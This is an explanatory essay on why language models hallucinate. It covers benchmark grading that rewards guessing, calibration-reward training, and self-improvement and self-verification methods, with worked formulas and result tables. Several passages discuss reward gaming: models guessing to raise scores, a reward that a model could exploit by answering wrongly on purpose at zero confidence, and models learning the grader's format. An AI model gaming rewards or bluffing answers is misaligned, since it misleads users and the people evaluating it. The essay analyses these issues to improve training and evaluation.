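Models also make mistakes when the question contains everything needed to answer it. DeepSeek-V3 gave "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Better models can fix this sort of mistake, but reasoning cannot recover a fact the model doesn't know, such as a stranger's birthday.

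### Facts that appear only once

The argument grew out of an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which considers a model that produces text without a prompt. The paper separates arbitrary facts from systematic ones such as arithmetic. One of its examples of an arbitrary fact is that a named person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain place last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should assign such sentences a high probability. But almost any such sentence that the model composes itself will be false.

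To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and Vempala used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of training facts that appear exactly once estimates how much of the language consists of facts missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is, with high probability, close to this share or higher.

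Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. If the training data contain $N$ examples and $sr$ is the share of them that are facts seen once, then with probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Take 100 million birthday examples, 20% of them about people who appear once. The correction for wrong dates is about 0.005 and the correction for sample size about 0.015, so the model will state a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time, less $\delta$. The researchers also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is at most slightly above $sr$, so the bound can't be much improved.

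The theory makes different predictions for different kinds of fact. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to keep inventing references. They saw none for errors in arithmetic either. The functions in a private code library, by contrast, never appear in the training data. The theorem assumes that questions resemble the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where they don't. Public writing about code also rarely contains the sentence "I don't know what this function does", so a model that imitates that writing will nearly always supply an answer.

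### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

After pretraining, developers train a model to be useful, and at this stage they could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores one point, a guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero.

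They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, with no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, one of the nine, passes a model's code only if it satisfies a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit, but its scale suggests that an admission of ignorance could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Adding a few hallucination tests won't change this while the main rankings reward guessing.

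Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 90% confidence |
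|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a 60% guess has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so abstaining is better. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Several school examinations have used penalties like these, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new in that it would state the threshold in each question and build the penalties into mainstream benchmarks. A hidden penalty favors models that abstain often if it is high and models that guess often if it is low. When the penalty is stated, the best rule at every threshold is to answer only when confidence exceeds that threshold. Testers can then vary the threshold and check whether the model's error rate changes with it, without asking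 the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake does. The launch article for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' benchmark of factual knowledge, argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail can be useful in writing new software. An invented function does little harm if the programmer's tests catch it within seconds, but far more if no test covers the code that calls it.

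The arithmetic shows only that guessing raises the expected score under this kind of grading. It doesn't show that grading made current models overconfident, and a survey of ten benchmarks can't show that either. Training experiments provide better evidence, because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same.

### Adding calibration to the reward

Developers train many reasoning models with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by comparing the answer with a known solution or by running a test. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, whatever confidence the model expresses. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained this way on mathematics, its average confidence rose steadily from about 0.88 to above 0.98. On a set of competition problems, the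 part of its calibration error due to overconfidence grew from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was solving more of them. Ma, Wen and colleagues explain that a reward for correctness alone is highest when all the probability is on correct responses, and that it does not stop the model from concentrating that probability on a single response.

Damani and colleagues, whose correctness-only model ended up with near-constant confidence, also tried a different reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally a confidence $q$. Let $C$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

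$$R = C - (q - C)^2,$$

which is the usual point for correctness minus the Brier score of that one answer.

One might worry that a model could game this reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which makes the Brier penalty zero. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. For an answer with probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2,$$

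which is largest at $q = p$. Substituting $q = p$ leaves $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and to state its true probability. At $p = 0.6$ the expected reward is 0.36 with a stated confidence of 60% and only 0.2 with 100%. The deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct has an expected reward of at most $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, again earns 0. The model would then do better to be wrong on purpose, so the theorem needs a bounded scoring rule.

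RLCR still rewards a guess, since $p^2$ is never negative, but the guess must come with a realistic percentage, so someone else can decide whether to use it. Under the penalty proposed by Kalai and colleagues, the model itself decides whether to give the guess.

Damani and colleagues trained their Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. They removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size to predict which of the ordinary model's answers were correct.

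| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary training lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37. The model was still far too confident, but it was right more often, which alone narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. On the other six datasets, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR reduced the error on those six to 0.21 and also ranked answers better than the classifier did.

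Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only lowered its error on the six sets to 0.39. The RLCR model reached 0.26 without writing any analysis. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward, as we would expect if the reward was the problem. But an error of 0.21 is still large, and on unfamiliar question sets the RLCR model sometimes assigned high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

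### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues found a larger drop on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Accuracy there was 40.0% with ordinary training when the model also had to state its confidence, and 32.8% with RLCR. On a set of programming problems, accuracy fell from 32.0% to 26.7%.

They attribute this to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. Training for accuracy makes correct responses more frequent. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, this raises average confidence, but calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering it. The proof shows that the training steps for the two goals then point in opposing directions. However, it treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, although a step towards accuracy also raises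 that target. The conflict may therefore be milder than the formula suggests. It also does not contradict the RLCR theorem, which describes the best final model, not how training reaches it.

Their alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards the solution and the stated confidence separately. The solution is rewarded only for correctness. The confidence is rewarded for matching a blend of this answer's correctness and the share of the model's attempts at the same question that were correct. DCPO scored 41.6% on the 2024 AIME, with an ECE of 0.188, compared with 0.224 for RLCR and 0.515 for ordinary training.

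The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so a seven-point gap amounts to about two problems, even with repeated attempts. On average across five mathematics sets, the model with ordinary training scored 57.4% when it had to state a confidence and 60.4% when it didn't. It scored 56.5% with RLCR and 60.8% with DCPO, with nearly equal calibration errors of 0.139 and 0.128 respectively.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, ran both methods again on the same Qwen3 model, with three training runs each.

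| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Code accuracy | Code ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

RLCR again lost a few points of accuracy. DCPO kept its accuracy, but on mathematics it calibrated the model no better than ordinary training did. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that both methods have the model write its confidence as a numeral, and in practice it uses only a handful of numerals, so right and wrong answers often get the same one.

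Their own method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and uses the model's relative probability for them as its confidence, much as P(True) does with two words. This number is computed rather than sampled, so ordinary gradient descent can correct it directly. CREDO also gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 72.1% accuracy without the extra weighting. A good confidence estimate can thus help a model learn to answer, which is evidence against an unavoidable conflict between calibration and accuracy. The drawback seen with RLCR seems to come from combining both goals in a single reward.

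All these methods need an answer key during training, so a model used with a private library may have to rely on calibration learned in other domains. RLCR's ECE on code was 0.075 after training on code but 0.228 after training on mathematics.

### Progress on tests that penalise wrong answers

Published results since late 2025 show what happened to commercial models once a prominent benchmark began to penalise guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. Models get no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. If $c$ answers are correct, $i$ incorrect and $p$ partly correct, and the model declines $a$ questions, then

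$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model does not answer correctly.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 4.8. In December 2026, the top model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the benchmark, was Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. Since it didn't answer 21% of questions correctly, its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57% (51% to 63%, allowing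 for rounding). The table gives similar calculations for three of the 2025 models.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

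Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus, mostly because it has the right answer more often. When it doesn't, it seems to guess at least as often as the older model. The two models were tested on somewhat different questions, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. This change lowered most models' scores, which makes the gain in knowledge more impressive, but it also means the two hallucination rates are only roughly comparable.

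Other developers have made models that guess much less. The lowest hallucination rate was 26% in November 2025, and two Gemini 4 models now have rates of 4%. This is good evidence that training can change how often a model guesses. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, though, because a model can achieve it by declining almost everything it finds difficult. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

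Older reports of hallucination can also mislead, because models change quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a claim as expired if the trend across models had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. They found that 44% of the claims had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

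The claim that models often invent references was among those that no longer held. A 2023 study found that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely produced fake ones. Hallucinations in niche domains had become less common but had not disappeared, and models still invented software packages. Kalai and Vempala predicted roughly this pattern, with errors fading fastest for facts that many documents repeat. Larger models and better training could also have produced it.

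### Public knowledge and private facts

These results may not help the programmer much, because the test covers public facts. Jackson and colleagues drew their questions from published, authoritative sources. Models have probably not just memorised the test, since most of the questions are unpublished and Artificial Analysis found almost identical scores on the published and unpublished ones. But a developer can raise the net score by training a larger model on more text, which does not help with functions that only one company has written down.

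Training to abstain is more likely to transfer to a private domain. The HotpotQA experiment rewarded lower confidence when a necessary paragraph was missing, and many errors in private domains also come from missing information. If the assistant had learned to notice that it had no documentation for one library, it could do the same for any library.

But a model can follow the penalty rule only if its confidence is roughly right. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident about a company function called `merge`, because it knows the pandas one, but is right only 45% of the time. With a threshold of 0.75 it will answer, and its expected score is $0.45 - 0.55 \times 3 = -1.2$. The penalty lowers the score for a mistake without making the model any more likely to avoid it. Further training on graded questions about `merge` would lower the model's confidence, but because of the labels rather than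 the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their theory. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, nothing in the question or the answer reveals the error, and their definition of an error doesn't cover it. The same problem can arise when a model is given a contract clause about "Trademarks" without the contract's definition of the term.

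## The view that checking is easier than answering

Training a model with penalties or calibration rewards requires an answer key, and a company rarely has one for its private code library. Another view is that a model can partly make up for the missing key by checking its own answers. Filling in a sudoku grid takes trial and error, while checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits. If a language model is likewise better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, it can make many attempts and train on those it judges to be good.

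Computer science gives the idea some support, because for many problems every known way of finding a solution takes far longer than checking one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that something similar holds for a model's own probabilities. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response can be intractable because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. A model may therefore give a good answer a higher probability than any other and still seldom produce it.

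### Sampling, judging and retraining

In the basic method, the model produces several answers to each question. A judge scores them, the trainer keeps the best ones, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count any such loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human labelling, even when the judge is a separate program. The main versions differ in who or what judges the answers.

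*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, uses an answer key to check a model's answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning whenever it ended in the correct answer and trained the original model on it. The newly trained model then tried the questions again, and they repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

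A model learns nothing this way from questions it always gets wrong. For those, the researchers gave the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and added the question, reasoning and answer to the training set without the hint. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training it on the answers alone, without reasoning, gave 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model about 30 times larger reached 73.0%. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

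The answer key in STaR doesn't separate good reasoning from lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, half of all random guesses would pass, along with the reasoning that led to them. The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds without help, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. STaR shows that a model can learn from its own reasoning, but the method relies on outside evidence from the answer key. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that the majority answer among several samples might replace the key.

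A self-rewarding model acts as its own judge, so it doesn't need an answer key. It reads a question and a proposed answer, explains its assessment and gives a score, for example from 1 to 10. The trainer can then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answers or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

A model may score its own answers too generously. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models score their own answers in this way, and 10 was the most common score for every model. Such generous scores can still be useful if right answers get a 10 more often than wrong ones do. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that demonstrated improvements track the strength of the checking signal. They rank formal proof checkers as the strongest signal and a model's unaided assessment of itself as the weakest.

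### Treating the majority answer as correct

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the majority vote as a training reward. The model trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. For each question it writes 64 responses, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. The model trains on 32 of the 64 responses. Later rounds use new responses from the updated model, so the labels can improve as the model does.

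The table gives average accuracy before and after training for four of the models. AMC is a mathematics competition like AIME, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
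| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

A model trained on its own majority-vote answers can become more accurate than the original majority vote that supplied its first labels. After a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on AMC, its average accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its original majority vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training on majority labels did nearly as well as training on the real answers.

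Wrong labels do less damage than their number suggests, because most rewards can still be correct. On AIME 2024, the majority answer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, used as the label, was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Suppose the most common answer to a problem is wrong and appears in 16% of the responses, while 4% are right. The remaining 80% give other wrong answers, so they correctly receive no reward.

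Every response rewarded on this problem is wrong, so the 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Such training made a model worse on some problems, which *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes to repeated rewards for wrong responses. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), voting can also amplify noise when agreement is weak.

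Some of the gain may also come from shorter answers. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses could not exceed 3,072 tokens, so the original model may have been cut off on problems it could solve. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on hard problems to a lack of prior knowledge. The results on science questions fit this explanation, with changes between −1.4 and +4.9 points in the table. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise reports significant gains only where the model and the task were already well matched. This suggests that gains would be small for a private library, where the model starts with little relevant knowledge.

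### When a filter helps

Whether the judge is a score, a vote or a self-check, simple arithmetic decides if keeping the accepted answers improves the training set. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers is right, and the check accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. Out of $N$ answers, $pN$ are right and the check accepts $paN$ of those. It also accepts $(1-p)bN$ of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those kept is therefore

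$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Subtracting the original share gives

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Unless the answers are all right or all wrong, this is positive exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. For a check that only accepts or rejects, the AUROC is $(1 + a - b)/2$, which is above 0.5 under the same condition.

| Right before, $p$ | Right answers accepted, $a$ | Wrong answers accepted, $b$ | Right among those kept | AUROC of the check |
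|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

In the first case, the share of kept answers that are right is $0.54/(0.54 + 0.12) = 0.82$, so training on them should help. The second check accepts most right answers, but it accepts wrong ones at almost the same rate, so 78% of the training set is still wrong. The third check increases the share of wrong answers because it accepts them at a higher rate than right ones, as TinyLlama's self-check did on popular misconceptions.

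A very strict check can also work. If it accepts only 30% of right answers but 5% of wrong ones, it raises the share of right answers from 20% to 60%. The model has to produce many more answers to fill the training set, but computing time is usually cheaper than expert labels. Self-training is appealing largely because an unreliable check is good enough as long as it accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

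Pooling domains can make a filter look better than it is, just as it can inflate an AUROC. A check that accepts every answer about pandas and rejects every answer about the private library will raise the overall share of correct answers in the training set, but it will leave the set with no examples about the private library.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues turned the improvement from filtering into a measure of how much a model could learn from its own judgements. Let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability that model $f$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $J(f)$ be its average accuracy. A verifier $g$ scores each answer, and a rule $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Filtering changes the model's distribution of answers to

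$$f_{w}(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w\bigl(\hat{u}_g(x,y)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$ is the verifier's score. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_w) - J(f).$$

In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. For a single question and a check that accepts or rejects, the gap is $p' - p$. Since the weights apply within each question, a check can't produce a gap by favouring easy questions.

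The gap measures how much the checks help before any training. Accuracy after training can be misleading, because a model may simply learn to put its answers in the format the grader expects. Song and colleagues saw this with two Qwen models, whose accuracy after one round of training rose by more than the gap could explain. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are probably hard to spot.

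The study used 128 sampled answers per question from models that had received no chat training. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had almost no positive gaps. When models wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. A stronger verifier also increased the gap, while a stronger generator reduced it because its mistakes were harder to detect.

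Different checks caught different mistakes. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gap was 5.3 points when the check used the probability of the word "Correct" and 2.8 points when it used a written score. Keeping only the answers that passed both checks raised the gap to 7.7 points.

The sudoku results were more surprising. On small 4-by-4 puzzles, Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% unaided and 25.8% when its answers were filtered by its own checks. The Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing, although such a grid is trivial for a computer to check. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining includes many examples of mathematics being checked but very few of sudoku. If so, a model that has never seen anyone check a company's procedures could fail to check them, even if they are easy to check in principle.

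On trivia, models of every size showed no useful gap between checking and answering. Qwen2 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% of Natural Questions correctly, and filtering their answers added less than one percentage point. The researchers think this is because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and checking adds little in either case. Even on mathematics, the gap shrank almost to zero after two or three rounds of training.

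### How sharpening works

Training a model on its own output cannot give it information that it did not already have. Huang and colleagues explain the gains as sharpening: training shifts probability towards responses that the model already rates highly but does not reliably produce. If $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ is the model's own rating of response $y$ to question $x$, a fully sharpened model always gives

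$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x).$$

The rating could be a written score or the share of samples that agree, so TTRL fits the description too. For their theory, Huang and colleagues use the logarithm of the original model's probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. Reinforcement learning with this reward, and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, leads to

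$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model gives three possible responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With $\beta = 1$ the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability of the first response rises to 89%, and it approaches 100% as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero.

Sharpening by sampling works only if the model sometimes produces the response it rates highest. Huang and colleagues measure how rare that response is with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of $1/\pi(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the most likely response. If that response has a probability of 5% on every question, the coefficient is 20, and the model needs about 20 samples to produce it once. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed for sharpening grows in proportion to this coefficient.

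In their training experiments, they sampled 50 responses per question, kept the most likely one and fine-tuned the model on these responses. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics, compared with the original model always choosing the most likely next token. Most of the models they tested also produced at least one right answer in 50 samples for most questions, so better judges could improve the results further. However, on tasks with only two or four options, random guessing would nearly always hit the right answer within 50 tries.

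The formula does not depend on which response is correct. If the 60% response follows the company's rule and the others are slips, sharpening removes the slips. But sharpening makes the correct response rarer if the 60% response follows the public rule and the 30% response follows the company's. The case for self-training therefore depends on models rating right answers above wrong ones. In a new domain, they would have to do this for facts they have barely seen.

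### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Recent experiments suggest that a model needs less exposure to a fact to recognise it than to recall it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease, and wrote ten sentences for each. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure, to accept the right cure and to reject a wrong one.

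In every model, checking improved before answering did. For a time, a model could judge whether a proposed cure was correct at well above chance, but could almost never name the cure itself. With enough training the two abilities usually converged, though in one small Phi-4 model they never did. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, accuracy at naming the cure collapsed, while accuracy at checking it declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

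The most encouraging finding in the literature for a bespoke domain is probably that models can be better at checking answers than at producing them. A modest amount of training on a company's documentation might make a model usable for checking function names before it is usable for programming. Commercial models show a similar pattern on obscure public facts. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones.

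With these numbers ($p = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.12$), the filtering formula gives 87% right among the answers kept. This figure is too high if the model accepts its own mistakes more often than it accepts scores that someone else has altered. It probably does, since a model's wrong answers are ones it rates as plausible.

The same difference may explain why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia. They had models check their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the false candidates themselves. Davidson and colleagues' own explanation is that the models tested on trivia had seen the facts often enough to answer as well as they could check. But even the largest model got 59% of the questions wrong, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

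### When a local rule replaces a general one

Davidson and colleagues also tested what happens when a fact changes. After the models had learned the first cure, the researchers replaced it with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. When asked for the cure, the models then gave the new one and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to check. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the training sentences included no statement that the old cure was wrong.

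Commercial models show traces of it. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song held a certain position on the American singles chart in a certain week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later.

A company's private library can create the same conflict. In pandas, `merge` by default keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables. Suppose the company's own `merge` keeps every row of the first table, and a developer fine-tunes the assistant on the company's documentation. If the pattern from the experiments holds, the assistant will mostly write code that follows the new rule, but when it checks code, it will still accept code that assumes the pandas default.

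Most of the assistant's mistakes with `merge` are likely to come from that assumption, so the check will accept wrong answers almost as often as right ones. If 30% of the answers are right and the check accepts 95% of right ones and 90% of wrong ones, filtering raises the share of right answers to just 31%. The same check could work well on the company's invented function names, because no older rule conflicts with them, so a good average score across the library would hide the problem with `merge`.

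A local rule is also harder to learn than an updated fact, because the general rule remains true elsewhere. The assistant must still know how `merge` works in pandas and apply each rule in the right codebase. It might help to add training sentences that explicitly reject the general rule, such as "unlike in pandas, `merge` here keeps every row of the first table". Davidson and colleagues did not test this, and someone who knows the company's rules would have to write the sentences.

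## The view that a model's checks share its blind spots

An assistant that assumes the pandas default for `merge` when it writes code will probably assume it again when it reviews the code. Critics of self-verification expect this to be the norm in a new domain. The model answers and checks with the same weights, and often with the same prompt, so a fact that was missing when it wrote the answer is still missing when it checks the answer. The check can therefore catch only mistakes that conflict with something the model knows.

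A small calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose two companies each have a private function called `merge`. At company A it follows the pandas default, and at company B it keeps every row of the first table. Programmers at both companies ask the same question in the same words, and nothing in the prompt reveals where they work. When the model checks code, it accepts the pandas version 90% of the time and the other version 60% of the time. At company A the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.65. At company B the two rates change places and the AUROC is 0.35. With acceptance rates $a$ and $b$, the sum is always

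$$\frac{1 + a - b}{2} + \frac{1 + b - a}{2} = 1,$$

because the model's behaviour can't depend on information it doesn't have. A check that helps where the local rule matches the public one does as much harm where it doesn't.

The calculation doesn't apply if the model has had some exposure to the company's rule. In the experiments by Davidson and colleagues, models given a little training could recognise an invented fact before they could recall it. The calculation also doesn't apply to problems that contain everything needed to solve them, such as a sudoku grid. Self-checking should be most likely to work on these problems, but the best-known negative results come from them.

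### Asking a model to reconsider

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, compare correction to medicine. The model being corrected is the patient, a critic makes the diagnosis, and a third component applies the treatment. The critic can be an outside tool, such as a program that runs the model's code, or the model itself.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could correct their own reasoning. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems and then answered again, for up to two rounds. They used three datasets on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Those papers had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so Huang and colleagues ran it both with and without the key.

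| Model | Questions | First answer | After two self-reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA, no documents | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA, no documents | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

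Without the key, accuracy fell in every case. Some of the differences are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions in each of the first two sets and 100 in the third. Other wordings of the review request also failed to raise accuracy above that of the first answer.

The gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look. The common-sense questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong. Someone who knew only which answers were wrong could try two of the other four options at random for each and correct half of the errors on average, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

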